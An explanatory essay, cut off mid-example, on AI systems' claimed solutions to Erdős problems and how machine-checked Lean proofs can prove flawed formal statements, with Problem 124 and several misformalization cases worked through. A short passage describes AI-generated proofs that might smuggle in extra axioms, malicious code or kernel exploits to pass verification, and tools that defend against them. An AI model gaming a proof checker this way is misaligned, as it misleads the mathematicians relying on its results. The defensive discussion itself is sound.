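# AI claims to have solved open mathematical problems, and the flawed formal statements behind some of them

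## What does a machine-checked proof of an open problem establish, and what does it leave unchecked?

Since 2025, AI companies, academics and hobbyists have reported that AI systems solved open problems in mathematics (problems with no known answer). Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before he died in 1996. Many reported solutions include a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

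The check is strict, and mathematicians have good reason to trust it, but it doesn't establish everything implied by the headline "AI solves open problem". In several cases Lean correctly accepted a proof but the announcement was still wrong, because the theorem in the code was easier than the problem people had in mind, the printed problem contained a mistake, or somebody had solved it decades earlier.

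### Reading a theorem in Lean

Lean is a program of the kind mathematicians call a proof assistant. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians later adopted it for proofs. The twin prime conjecture, for example, can be stated in Lean. The conjecture is that p + 2 is also prime for infinitely many primes p, as with 11 and 13, and number theorists have tried to prove it since the nineteenth century.

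```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) := by
  sorry
```

- `theorem twin_primes` gives the theorem a name. The name is only a label and has no effect on what the theorem means.
- `(n : ℕ)` introduces an arbitrary natural number n. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0.
- The colon at the end of the first line separates what the theorem takes as given from what it claims.
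- `∃ p : ℕ,` means "there is a natural number p such that".
- `n < p` means that p is larger than n, and `∧` means "and".
- `Nat.Prime p` and `Nat.Prime (p + 2)` mean that p is prime and that p + 2 is prime.
- `:=` ends the statement. The proof comes after it, and `by` opens a proof made of step-by-step instructions.
- `sorry` holds the place of a proof that nobody has supplied yet.

Put together: whatever number n you pick, a pair of twin primes lies beyond it. That is the same as having infinitely many pairs.

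Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. The English sentence about infinitely many primes is the informal statement, the form a problem takes in a paper or on a website. `Nat.Prime` is defined outside these three lines, in Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that the Lean community maintains. Most Lean statements use Mathlib's definitions, so anyone who wants to know exactly what a theorem means has to read or trust those definitions too.

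Lean compiles a file that has the word `sorry` in place of a proof, but gives a warning. A collection of open conjectures in Lean is therefore a collection of statements that end in `sorry`, and solving one means replacing `sorry` with a proof.

### What the kernel checks

Lean expands a proof into a complete chain of elementary logical steps. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks these steps and accepts or rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether any human could follow it.

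The most extreme use of this method so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory, with the help of the company's model Claude. He released roughly 17 million lines of Lean instead of a readable proof. Hindustan Times reported that Lean's developers ran the code through the checker and a day later expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Nobody is going to read all of that code, but the method's great attraction is that a person has to read only the statement of the hypothesis, which takes a few lines in Lean.

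*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, describes a series of increasingly strict checks for a proof that Lean has accepted. In an editor, two blue ticks appear beside a finished theorem, even when it depends on an earlier one that still contains `sorry`. A user can catch this by asking Lean to print the theorem's axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean takes without proof. An ordinary complete proof uses at most three standard axioms. A leftover `sorry` shows up as an extra axiom, as does any assumption that the prover added.

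The manual recommends a stricter tool, Comparator, for code that might be written to trick the system, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. Comparator rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in a trusted file. The kernel can also have bugs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper behind Google DeepMind's repository of conjectures in Lean, mentions one exploit that developers have since fixed. Programmers have written independent versions of the kernel in other languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

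LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* puts the usual view bluntly: "The kernel is the only thing you need to trust." For the validity of a proof that is nearly right. For the claim that an AI solved open problem X it is a long way off, because four things have to hold before that claim is true:

1. The kernel accepts the proof, and the proof uses no assumptions beyond the standard ones.
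2. The formal statement matches the informal statement.
3. The informal statement matches what the person who posed the problem meant.
4. Nobody had already solved the problem.

The kernel checks the proof and nothing else on this list. To see how little protection it gives against a bad statement, change one symbol in the twin prime theorem, replacing the first `∧` ("and") with `→` ("implies"):

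```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

This version has a complete one-line proof, with no `sorry`. The statement is now that for every natural number n there is a number p such that, *if* p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof picks p = 0. Zero is never larger than a natural number, so the "if" part is false, and in logic an implication with a false "if" part counts as true. The kernel therefore accepts the proof, although the theorem, still named `twin_primes`, establishes nothing about twin primes.

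The Lean Language Reference distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means. It lists human error in the trusted statement as a remaining risk even after the strictest check. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in a February 2026 post that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence when used correctly. But he warned that a "Lean certificate" produced by an AI without supervision from a Lean expert may be worthless, either because the proof brings in extra axioms or malicious code, or because a subtle error in the statement lets the claim through on a technicality. He thought the second risk was greater when an AI also wrote the statement.

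Another gap arises when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, because the kernel doesn't check whether the answer is meaningful. Suppose the question is "What is the smallest n with property P?" A solver could answer, in Lean, "the smallest n with property P", and the kernel would accept this with only a proof that some such n exists. *Formal Conjectures* uses separate placeholders for the answer and the proof, and leaves it to mathematicians, or to AI systems capable of real mathematical reasoning, to judge whether the answer is meaningful.

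The remaining conditions are also much slower to check. Only someone who knows both Lean and the field can confirm that a formal statement matches the informal one. What Erdős meant is partly a historical question, and nobody can ask him now. A search can support the claim that a problem was open but never quite establish it, because the literature is vast and the search may have missed a solution. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running a Google DeepMind system on the problems in a large online catalogue of Erdős's questions. Their longest and hardest step was finding out whether the solutions were already in print and whether they addressed the intended problem. They note that formal verification doesn't help with either question.

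### Three levels of misformalization

A misformalization is a formal statement that fails to capture the problem its proposer intended. *Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three levels by where the fault lies.

In a translation error, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but whoever writes it in Lean gets it wrong. The arrow in the second twin prime theorem is an example.

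An underspecified source leaves out conditions that experts would fill in. In conversation, a number theorist might state Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number is the sum of two primes", and any colleague would understand "greater than 2". A literal translation into Lean lacks that condition and is false, since 2 is not the sum of two primes. An AI system can refute it in a line or so, and someone could then carelessly announce a disproof of Goldbach's conjecture.

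A source error is a mistake in the informal statement itself. Legendre's conjecture is that a prime always lies between n² and (n + 1)², for every positive n. If a survey article misprinted the second expression as (n + 1)³, a faithful translation of the article would give a statement that has been provable since the 1850s, when Chebyshev proved that for every positive m some prime is larger than m and at most 2m. Setting m = n² proves the misprinted conjecture, because 2n² is smaller than (n + 1)³.

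These three cases take different skills to detect. A careful reader can find a translation error by comparing the Lean statement with the English one. That comparison won't reveal the error in the misprinted Legendre conjecture, because the Lean matches the misprinted English. Only someone who knows the subject or checks an earlier source will notice it. *Formal Conjectures* likewise notes that, for a Lean expert who doesn't know the field, translation errors are the easiest to fix and source errors the hardest.

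An error in a formal statement can make a problem easier, leave it just as hard, or make it impossible to prove. Most open problems are hard, but a misstated one is often easy. An AI system that tries hundreds of statements will tend to succeed on the easy ones, so flawed statements should make up a larger share of the "solved" problems than of the whole collection. This fits the experience of the repository's maintainers, who mainly find misformalizations when they inspect the proofs and disproofs that automated provers return.

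### The Erdős Problems site and Formal Conjectures

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős's questions in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. He turned the list into a website mostly for his own convenience, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. The Erdős Problems site has an entry for each problem, with a statement, its status, references, remarks on partial progress and any cash prize Erdős offered. In August 2025 Bloom added discussion threads, and an active community of professionals and amateurs formed around them. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* presents a snapshot of the site's database from 17 October 2026. It contains 1,221 problems, of which 576 are resolved and 645 are open or unresolved, and records a solution in Lean for 318 of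 them.

Formal Conjectures, a repository Google DeepMind released in May 2025, now holds several thousand statements in Lean, taken from the Erdős Problems site and many other sources. Human reviewers check the statements before they are added. A typical entry for an open problem has the informal statement as a comment, a tag such as "research open", and a Lean theorem ending in `sorry`.

Erdős's problems are close to ideal for AI developers. There are many of them, most take only a few lines to state, and they range from trivial oversights to famous conjectures, so a system of almost any strength has some to attempt. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well. Erdős had scattered them over more than a thousand papers. Once Bloom had collected them in one place, the AI labs "realized that this could effectively be a benchmark", Jared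 Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) described them as "something of a central benchmark" for the mathematical abilities of AI.

Having the statements already in Lean removes most of the remaining work. Boris Alexeev writes in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, could at first only try to fill in the `sorry` in a statement that somebody had already written in Lean. A user needed only to choose some problems, start the program and wait a few hours for a proof that Lean would check automatically. One such overnight run in late 2025 led to the claim about Erdős Problem 124. Alexeev is enthusiastic about these tools, but he found that misformalization was a big issue and more common than he had expected.

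A Lean version of an Erdős problem has usually been rewritten at least twice. Bloom explains on the Erdős Problems site that he often found Erdős's wording hard to understand or needlessly long, and that he sometimes replaced it with a version he considered more elegant. He asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. A volunteer, or now often an AI tool, then translates Bloom's sentence into Lean. Sometimes Erdős's intention can't be recovered, however the problem is worded. Problem 872 concerns a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers, one trying to prolong the game and the other to end it. Erdős never specified who moves first, and the answer may depend on this, according to the site's entry.

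Under each problem marked open, Erdős Problems carries a disclaimer that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that papers unknown to him may already solve the problem in part or in full. Bloom says the database is not up to date, and he advises readers not to assume that a problem listed as unsolved is in fact unsolved. The site's colour coding also groups the labels "open", "verifiable" and "falsifiable" together as open, as a contributor to Formal Conjectures points out in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth 2026).

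Feng and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from earlier work that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that experts have tried the problem and found it hard. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the rush of AI attempts, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, and some of the solutions were already years old.

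## What did the AI prove when it "solved" Erdős Problem 124?

In November 2025, Problem 124 was listed as open on the Erdős Problems site. It asks which whole numbers you can make by adding up powers of a few fixed bases. On the night of Friday 28 November, the mathematician Boris Alexeev picked several open problems by hand and left the AI system Aristotle to work on them while he slept. He had already tried it on Problem 488, a conjecture for which a person had found a counterexample, and Aristotle had disproved it too, working only from the formal statement. He woke to an email saying that Aristotle had proved the Lean statement of Problem 124. The proof had taken Aristotle about six hours, and Lean checked it in about a minute.

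Alexeev posted the result in the problem's discussion thread. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes him as believing that he had formalized "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page". That claim was careful, and it was true of the page as it then stood. The publicity was less careful, with Harmonic co-founder Vlad Tenev announcing on X that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

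By Sunday morning the news had reached the Lean community's chat forum, where Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, linked to a post by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, replied within the hour. He wrote that before everyone went crazy, somebody who cared about Erdős problems needed to confirm that the formal statement was right, and somebody needed to check the literature for an existing solution. He said he hadn't read the Lean code carefully but thought there was some issue with it.

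Bloom gave his verdict about three hours after the question and less than two days after Alexeev started the run. The proof was correct, and Erdős had asked this version of the problem in at least one source. But this version was very easy, and the AI's proof appeared to establish nothing about a harder version that Erdős had also asked.

### The problem of 1996 and the problem of 1997

A sequence of integers is complete if every integer beyond some point is a sum of its entries, with each entry used at most once. Mathematicians had known for some time that the products of powers of two bases form a complete sequence when the bases have no common factor, even if all the products with small exponents are removed. In *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, Burr, Erdős and colleagues (1996) asked the analogous question about the powers of several bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, listed together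 but not multiplied by one another.

Their conjecture concerns different bases d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, that satisfy two conditions. No number larger than 1 divides all of them (their greatest common divisor, or gcd, is 1), and

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The conjecture is that, for any exponent k ≥ 1, the powers still form a complete sequence after all those below the k-th are removed. This always excludes the power d⁰ = 1.

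No finite set of bases works without the condition on the fractions. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the corrected entry in Formal Conjectures, credits this observation to Carl Pomerance. For example, the fractions for bases 3 and 5 are 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to only 3/4. Even with the 1s included, the powers below 25 are 1, 3 and 9 from base 3 and 1 and 5 from base 5. They total 19, so you can't make any number from 20 to 24. This gap appears because the next powers, 25 and 27, are so close together. Powers of 3 and 5 come close together infinitely often (3¹⁹ and 5¹³ differ by about 5 per cent), and each time they leave another gap. In general, the powers of d below dᵉ add up to about dᵉ/(d − 1). So when the next powers of all the bases are near some number x, the powers below x add up to about x times the sum of the fractions, which falls short of x if that sum is less than 1.

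The gcd condition rules out cases such as the bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. Their fractions add up to slightly more than 1, but every power of these bases from the first upwards is even, so no sum of them can be odd.

Erdős asked the question again, this time in terms of digits, in two collections of problems that appeared in 1997, shortly after his death. A number whose digits in base d are all 0 or 1 is a sum of distinct powers of d. For example, 10 is 101 in base 3, which means 9 + 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of such numbers, with at most one from each base. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, you can write 21 as 10 + 4 + 7, which are 101 in base 3, 10 in base 4 and 10 in base 7.

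This version keeps the condition on the fractions but drops the gcd condition. The most important change is easy to miss because it comes from stating the problem in terms of digits. A number's last digit counts 1s, so this wording allows a 1 from every base, which the 1996 conjecture never does.

### The slip in the Lean statement

Aristotle worked from the Lean statement in Formal Conjectures, which translated the 1997 version and added a mistake of its own. The English comment above the theorem had the fractions adding up to at least 1, and the Lean below it had them adding up to exactly 1. In simplified notation, with `D` for the set of bases and `∑` for a sum over all of them:

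```
1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, 1 / (d - 1)     -- what the comment said
∑ d ∈ D, 1 / (d - 1) = 1     -- what the Lean said
```

This line is a hypothesis, meaning an assumption of the theorem. Making a hypothesis stricter weakens the theorem, because it then covers fewer cases. The bases 3, 4 and 7 still qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, but 3, 4 and 5 don't, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12. Dropping a base from 3, 4 and 5 doesn't help, because no selection from those three fractions adds up to 1. A proof of the Lean statement as Aristotle found it would have left a large part of even the 1997 problem unsolved.

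Alexeev noticed the slip, corrected it, and had Aristotle prove the corrected statement as well. He then removed conditions he thought unnecessary, and Aristotle proved that version too, which is the "strengthening" in his comment. A separate Lean proof by the GitHub user cameronfreer, in *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, is similarly general. It allows bases as small as 2, and its conclusion holds for every natural number instead of only the sufficiently large ones.

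| Statement | Sum of the fractions | Smallest power allowed | Condition on common factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture of 1996 | at least 1 | dᵏ, for any chosen k ≥ 1 | gcd of the bases is 1 |
| Erdős's restatement of 1997 | at least 1 | 1 | none |
| Lean statement as Aristotle found it | exactly 1 | 1 | none |
| Strengthened statement | at least 1 | 1 | none |

Accounts of Problem 124 can seem to contradict each other because they describe different texts. The *Formal Conjectures* paper mentions an unintended extra hypothesis, whereas Tao wrote that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. The extra hypothesis is almost certainly that the sum is at most 1, which came from a translation error in the Lean, where the sum had to be exactly 1 instead of at least 1. Erdős's omission, in 1997, was the rule that the powers start above 1. Alexeev's account fits with both, since he reported the Lean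 error when he posted the proof and later wrote about the change in Erdős's wording.

The translation error weakened the first result, but the problem was easy even without the error, because the same short argument proves the theorem with "= 1" and with "≥ 1".

### The proof, and why it needs the 1s

A forum user called tsaf wrote out the argument in ordinary language, and Bloom suggested that people read it and judge for themselves how hard the problem had been. It starts by listing all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, keeping repeats. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins

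1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, …

Each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it:

| Powers so far | Their sum | Next power |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7 | 17 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9 | 26 | 16 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 | 42 | 27 |

If each power is at most one more than the sum of the powers before it, you can make every number. Suppose the powers so far add up to S and let you make every number from 0 to S. Call the next power p. Adding p to each of those sums gives you every number from p to p + S. Since p is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the two runs, and you can now make everything from 0 to S + p. In the example, the three 1s give you 0 to 3, the power 3 extends this to 6, the power 4 extends it to 10, and so on. Mathematicians call this fact about increasing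 sequences Brown's criterion.

It remains to show that p never exceeds S + 1, whatever the bases. Stop just before some power p in the list. For each base d, let dᵉ be the first power of d that hasn't appeared yet. The powers of d that have appeared add up to

1 + d + d² + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1).

Since p is the smallest power still to come from any base, dᵉ is at least p. So base d has contributed at least (p − 1)/(d − 1) to the sum. Adding up the contributions of all the bases gives

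S ≥ (p − 1) × (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ p − 1.

The last step uses the condition on the fractions, which is exactly as strong as the argument needs. It shows that p is at most S + 1, which completes the proof. According to Google DeepMind's entry, Burr and colleagues showed that the bases 3, 4 and 7 give all sufficiently large integers, in a form that allows the 1s. The argument above gives all integers, for every set of bases that meets the condition.

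Now take away the 1s, as the 1996 conjecture requires even for k = 1. The list for 3, 4 and 7 becomes

3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, …

The entries still grow slowly enough, at least in the part shown here. For instance, 3 + 4 = 7, and the next power is 7. But the argument needs an unbroken run of numbers beginning at 0, and you can no longer make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Adding a new power to each number you can already make produces a shifted copy of the same list, gaps included. The copy fills some of the original gaps and leaves others, so you still can't make 15, 17, 18, 33, 42 or 51.

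Extending the list doesn't remove the problem. If the powers so far add up to S and some of them add up to n, the rest add up to S − n. Since you can't make 1 or 2, you can't make S − 1 or S − 2 from the same powers. Only later powers can fill those gaps. For example, the powers up to 27 add up to 66, so they can't make 64 or 65. Later powers fill both gaps, because 64 is a power of 4 and 65 is 49 + 16. A proof of the 1996 conjecture has to show that later powers fill all such gaps from some point on, for every permitted set of bases and every starting exponent. That depends on where the powers of different bases fall relative to one another, which the short proof doesn't need to address.

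### How much the result was worth

Bloom considered the problem about as hard as those in mathematical competitions, where AI systems had already had great success. Aristotle had earned the equivalent of a gold medal on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Bloom also wouldn't have been surprised if the problem had appeared in a competition, perhaps without Erdős's name attached, in which case the solution could have been in the system's training data. Another participant in Nguyễn's thread, TongKe Xue, asked whether anyone could measure how close a proof is to the nearest example in a system's training data, given that the labs keep that data private. Nobody in the thread had a way to do it, so Bloom's suspicion remains unconfirmed.

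He was also unimpressed that the problem had been "open for 30 years". He had never tried to solve it himself and had just copied it onto his site and moved on. Erdős had posed the easy version without his 1996 co-authors, in two fairly obscure collections.

It's harder to say what Erdős intended. Bloom speculated that he may have had the hard version in mind, known about the easy solution, and miswritten the problem. But then it is strange that the 1996 paper, by four experts, doesn't mention the easy solution. Bloom took this as weak evidence that they had overlooked it, so Erdős may have meant exactly what he wrote in 1997. The missing gcd condition is slight evidence for this too. The condition is unnecessary once 1s are allowed, so whoever dropped it may have done so on purpose. Alexeev thinks that Erdős probably intended a different formulation, and he tentatively classes the problem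 as a "high-level" misformalization, in which the human mathematician missed something. *Formal Conjectures* calls this kind of misformalization a source error.

Tao counted Problem 124 among a new kind of low-hanging fruit, open problems that are unexpectedly easy because of a technical flaw in their description. He says Erdős stated the problem in three papers but omitted the key hypothesis in two of them, which made that version a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody noticed this until Alexeev ran Aristotle. Tao's account seems the fairest short description of the AI's contribution. The ingredients were already known, but no one is on record as having combined them for this problem before.

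Buzzard was struck by how short the solution was. He thought it unlikely that most interesting problems have very short solutions, and he cited a theorem of logic which says that for every number B, some provable statement has a shortest proof B times as long as the statement itself. James Hanson, another participant, objected that the statements this theorem produces are artificial. No theorem guarantees that *interesting* statements need long proofs, and for all anyone knows, Fermat's Last Theorem has a three-page elementary proof. Hanson is right about the logic, and a short proof is poor evidence that a problem was easy to solve. Better evidence that Problem 124 was easy is that a standard criterion applies to it almost directly.

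Buzzard wrote that if the formal statement was faithful and the solution new, this was "a very rare event", and a bigger deal than solving a random question from an obscure paper. The trouble came from the first condition, whether the statement was faithful.

Alexeev accepts that the proof is simple, but he objects to how people used "Olympiad-level" to describe it. He prefers to say it comes from "The Book", Erdős's imaginary volume in which God keeps the most beautiful proof of every theorem. He finds it remarkable that one of the first open problems solved in this way had such a beautiful proof, and thinks this is perfect for an Erdős problem. The argument is indeed a pleasure to follow, and it uses the full strength of its one hypothesis. But a proof of the 1997 version brings no one closer to the 1996 conjecture, and readers could not tell from an announcement that Aristotle had "solved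 Problem 124" which version it had proved.

Joseph Myers suggested in the same thread that people should stop expecting a clear division between solved and unsolved problems. Some "unsolved" problems follow almost immediately from known results, so the easier ones overlap in difficulty with the harder competition problems. Bloom expected the AI systems of the time to make no progress on almost all of the other unsolved problems. He counted Problem 124 among the easier ones, along with Problem 481, which Aristotle also proved that week.

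### The 1996 conjecture since then

Within days of the run, Alexeev reported that the Erdős Problems site had changed its statement of Problem 124. The Formal Conjectures entry also changed. A May 2026 copy has separate theorems for the two versions, both using the definition `sumsOfDistinctPowers d k`, the set of sums of distinct powers of d with exponents of at least k. The theorem for the 1997 version sets k to 0, while the one for the 1996 version requires k to be nonzero and adds the gcd condition.

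Even the 1996 wording doesn't state that the set of bases has to be finite, a requirement that Ronald Graham, one of its authors, later noted. For infinite sets, the condition on the fractions is no longer necessary. In *On certain positive integer sequences*, Melfi constructed infinite sets of bases whose fractions have an arbitrarily small sum and whose powers still give every sufficiently large integer.

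Melfi described the problem as open for finite sets. Alexeev wrote in the days after his run that the 1996 conjecture still appeared to be open, and cameronfreer's notes also distinguish the solved variant from the open one. As of May 2026, Google DeepMind's entry credited Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the 1997 version, but for the 1996 version it listed only the four people who made the conjecture.

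## How can a small slip in the Lean translation make a hard problem easy?

The "= 1" slip in Problem 124 made the theorem cover too few cases, and a theorem weakened this way can be easy for an AI system to prove. Other slips make a theorem cover too many cases, which can make it easy to disprove.

### Which way an error pushes a theorem

Many theorems have the form "everything that satisfies these hypotheses has property P". Each extra hypothesis weakens such a theorem, and if nothing satisfies them all, the theorem is automatically true. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. Mathematicians call a statement like this vacuous.

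Dropping a hypothesis makes the theorem stronger, and often false, as with Goldbach's conjecture without "greater than 2". Alexeev ran into this with Problem 56, to which Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian found a counterexample in 1994, with a parameter equal to 212. When he tried to formalize their work, Aristotle returned a completely trivial counterexample with parameters like 2. The conjecture as written lacked a hypothesis that experts had more or less taken for granted. (Alexeev added it and got the real counterexample through Lean, after making an off-by-one error of his own.)

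For claims that something exists, the effects are reversed. An extra condition on the object makes the claim harder to prove, and a missing condition makes it easier because more objects qualify. Many problems mix the two forms, as in "for every sequence there are infinitely many pairs such that …", so the effect of an error depends on where in the statement it occurs.

*Formal Conjectures* divides translation errors into three types. Syntactic errors come from how Lean parses punctuation, and semantic errors come from how it represents numbers, operations and other objects. In a misrepresentation error, the translator has written something different from the English. The paper shows the Lean before and after correction for several real cases. Most of the faulty versions are easy to settle, though seeing why takes a little work.

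### A misplaced parenthesis

Problem 1054 concerns a function f. For a whole number n, f(n) is the smallest m such that adding up the first few divisors of m, in increasing order, gives exactly n. For example, f(7) = 4, because 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and no smaller m works. One part of the problem asks whether f(n)/n gets arbitrarily large as n grows, which mathematicians write as lim sup f(n)/n = ∞. In the Lean below, `⊤` stands for infinity:

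```
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)     -- before
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤     -- after
```

The two lines differ only in the position of the closing parenthesis. In the corrected line, Lean takes the lim sup of the numbers f(n)/n and compares the result with infinity. In the faulty line, the comparison is inside the parentheses, so Lean takes the lim sup of a sequence of statements, such as "f(1)/1 is infinite" and "f(2)/2 is infinite".

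Lean accepts this because Mathlib puts truth values in order, with False below True, so a sequence of statements also has a lim sup. It is True if infinitely many of the statements are true, and False otherwise. With the faulty line, the question becomes whether f(n)/n *equals* infinity for infinitely many n. An ordinary whole number divided by another is never infinite, so the answer is no, whatever the answer to Erdős's question.

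### Definitions that go wrong at the edges

Most semantic errors come from cases that a mathematician wouldn't think to mention. For instance, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The next two examples come from outside the Erdős list. In both, the fault is in a definition, so it affects every theorem that uses that definition.

The first definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + 5x + 7:

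```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)                -- before
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)      -- after
```

In Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, even powers that don't appear in it. The coefficient of x³ in 3x² + 5x + 7 is 0, which is even. Every polynomial has infinitely many zero coefficients above its degree, so none satisfied the first version, which required every coefficient to be odd. Any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true, and any claim that such a polynomial exists would have been false.

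The second definition concerns groups. A group is a set with an operation that behaves like addition or multiplication, and many infinite groups are built from a few elements called generators. The growth function counts how many elements you can reach in at most n steps, where each step applies a generator or its inverse. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, this count is at most C·nᵈ for every n ≥ 1. The whole numbers under addition have polynomial growth. Starting at 0 and moving by 1 in either direction, you can reach the 2n + 1 numbers from −n to n, and 2n + 1 is at most 3n.

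That last inequality holds for every n ≥ 1, but the Lean definition also required it for n = 0. In zero steps you can reach one element, the starting point, but the bound is 3·0 = 0. A larger C doesn't help. The bound at n = 0 can be positive only if d = 0, because Lean defines 0⁰ as 1. But then the bound is the constant C for every n, so the group has to be finite. As a result, a group satisfied `HasPolynomialGrowth` exactly when it was finite.

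Mikhail Gromov proved in 1981 that every finitely generated group with polynomial growth is virtually nilpotent, which roughly means that it is close to being commutative. The converse was already known and is much easier to prove. Under the faulty definition of polynomial growth, Gromov's deep theorem becomes a trivial statement about finite groups, and the converse becomes false, with the whole numbers as a counterexample. The correction replaced `∀ n : ℕ` with `∀ n > 0`.

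The Lean translation of Problem 274 went wrong because of a word that means one thing for sets and another for subgroups. The hours on a six-hour clock, numbered 0 to 5, form a group under addition that wraps around. The hours {0, 2, 4} form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Shifting them by 1 gives {1, 3, 5}, a coset. Together, the two pieces cover each hour exactly once, but they have the same size. The problem asks whether any group can be divided into two or more cosets that all have different sizes.

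The first translation used Mathlib's `Partition`. For ordinary sets, this has the usual meaning that the pieces don't overlap and together make up the whole. For subgroups, the pieces only have to *generate* the whole group, meaning that combining their elements gives every element of the group. On the six-hour clock, {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} have different sizes and generate everything (3 + 4 = 1, for example). They therefore counted as a partition in the Lean statement, even though neither contains 1 or 5.

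The same translation had a second fault, which made the question unanswerable. It introduced the group before the question, so a single answer, True or False, had to be right for every group with more than one element. But the answer is True for the six-hour clock and False for a two-hour clock, which has only one subgroup to use as a piece. The maintainers corrected this by asking whether *some* group has such a covering, and they wrote a new definition of the covering. They later changed the notation for yes-or-no questions throughout the repository, partly to avoid this kind of mistake.

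### Quantifiers in the wrong place

Problem 944 had a similar fault, but this one made the problem easy. The problem is about colouring the vertices of a graph so that no two joined vertices have the same colour. The question is whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph that needs exactly k colours, needs fewer whichever single vertex is deleted, and still needs k whichever r edges are deleted.

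```
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r                -- before
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r   -- after
```

In the faulty version, the set of vertices, `V`, was declared earlier in the file, and Lean treats such a variable as fixed before the theorem starts. So the solver couldn't choose the vertices to suit k and r, and the same set had to work for every k. A finite set fails because, for example, a graph with ten vertices can't need eleven colours. An infinite set fails too, because Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős proved in 1951 that an infinite graph needing k colours has a finite part that already needs all k, so deleting a vertex outside that part doesn't lower the number. The answer to the faulty statement was therefore provably "no" for every `V`, and the proof would not have addressed the original problem.

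*Formal Conjectures* classes this as misrepresentation, along with leaving out a hypothesis that the English states plainly. In another of its examples, such an omission made the Lean statement disprovable. Some of these errors start with uncertainty about what the English means. Rao (2025), in *Erdős Problem 288*, asked other contributors about a remark that something is "perhaps true with two intervals replaced by any k intervals", where "any k" could be translated as "for every k" or "there exists a k". A mathematician would read it as "every". With "there exists", a solver could choose k = 0, and the claim that there are finitely many choices would be immediately true because there is only one way to choose no intervals.

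Alexeev has also seen reversed inequalities, reversed quantifiers and a forgotten zero case. He suspects that mathematicians make more of these low-level errors in Lean than they would in a language like Python, because they are less familiar with Lean and don't run the code in the same way. I think the second reason is more fundamental. A wrong Python function usually gives a wrong output that somebody notices, but a wrong conjecture ending in `sorry` compiles just as a correct one does.

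### A zero in Problem 480

Aristotle exposed another forgotten zero in Problem 480. The problem is a conjecture of Newman about how evenly a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 can be spread out. Take two terms that are n places apart, xₘ and xₘ₊ₙ. The conjecture is that, for every sequence, infinitely many pairs (m, n) satisfy

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5·n).

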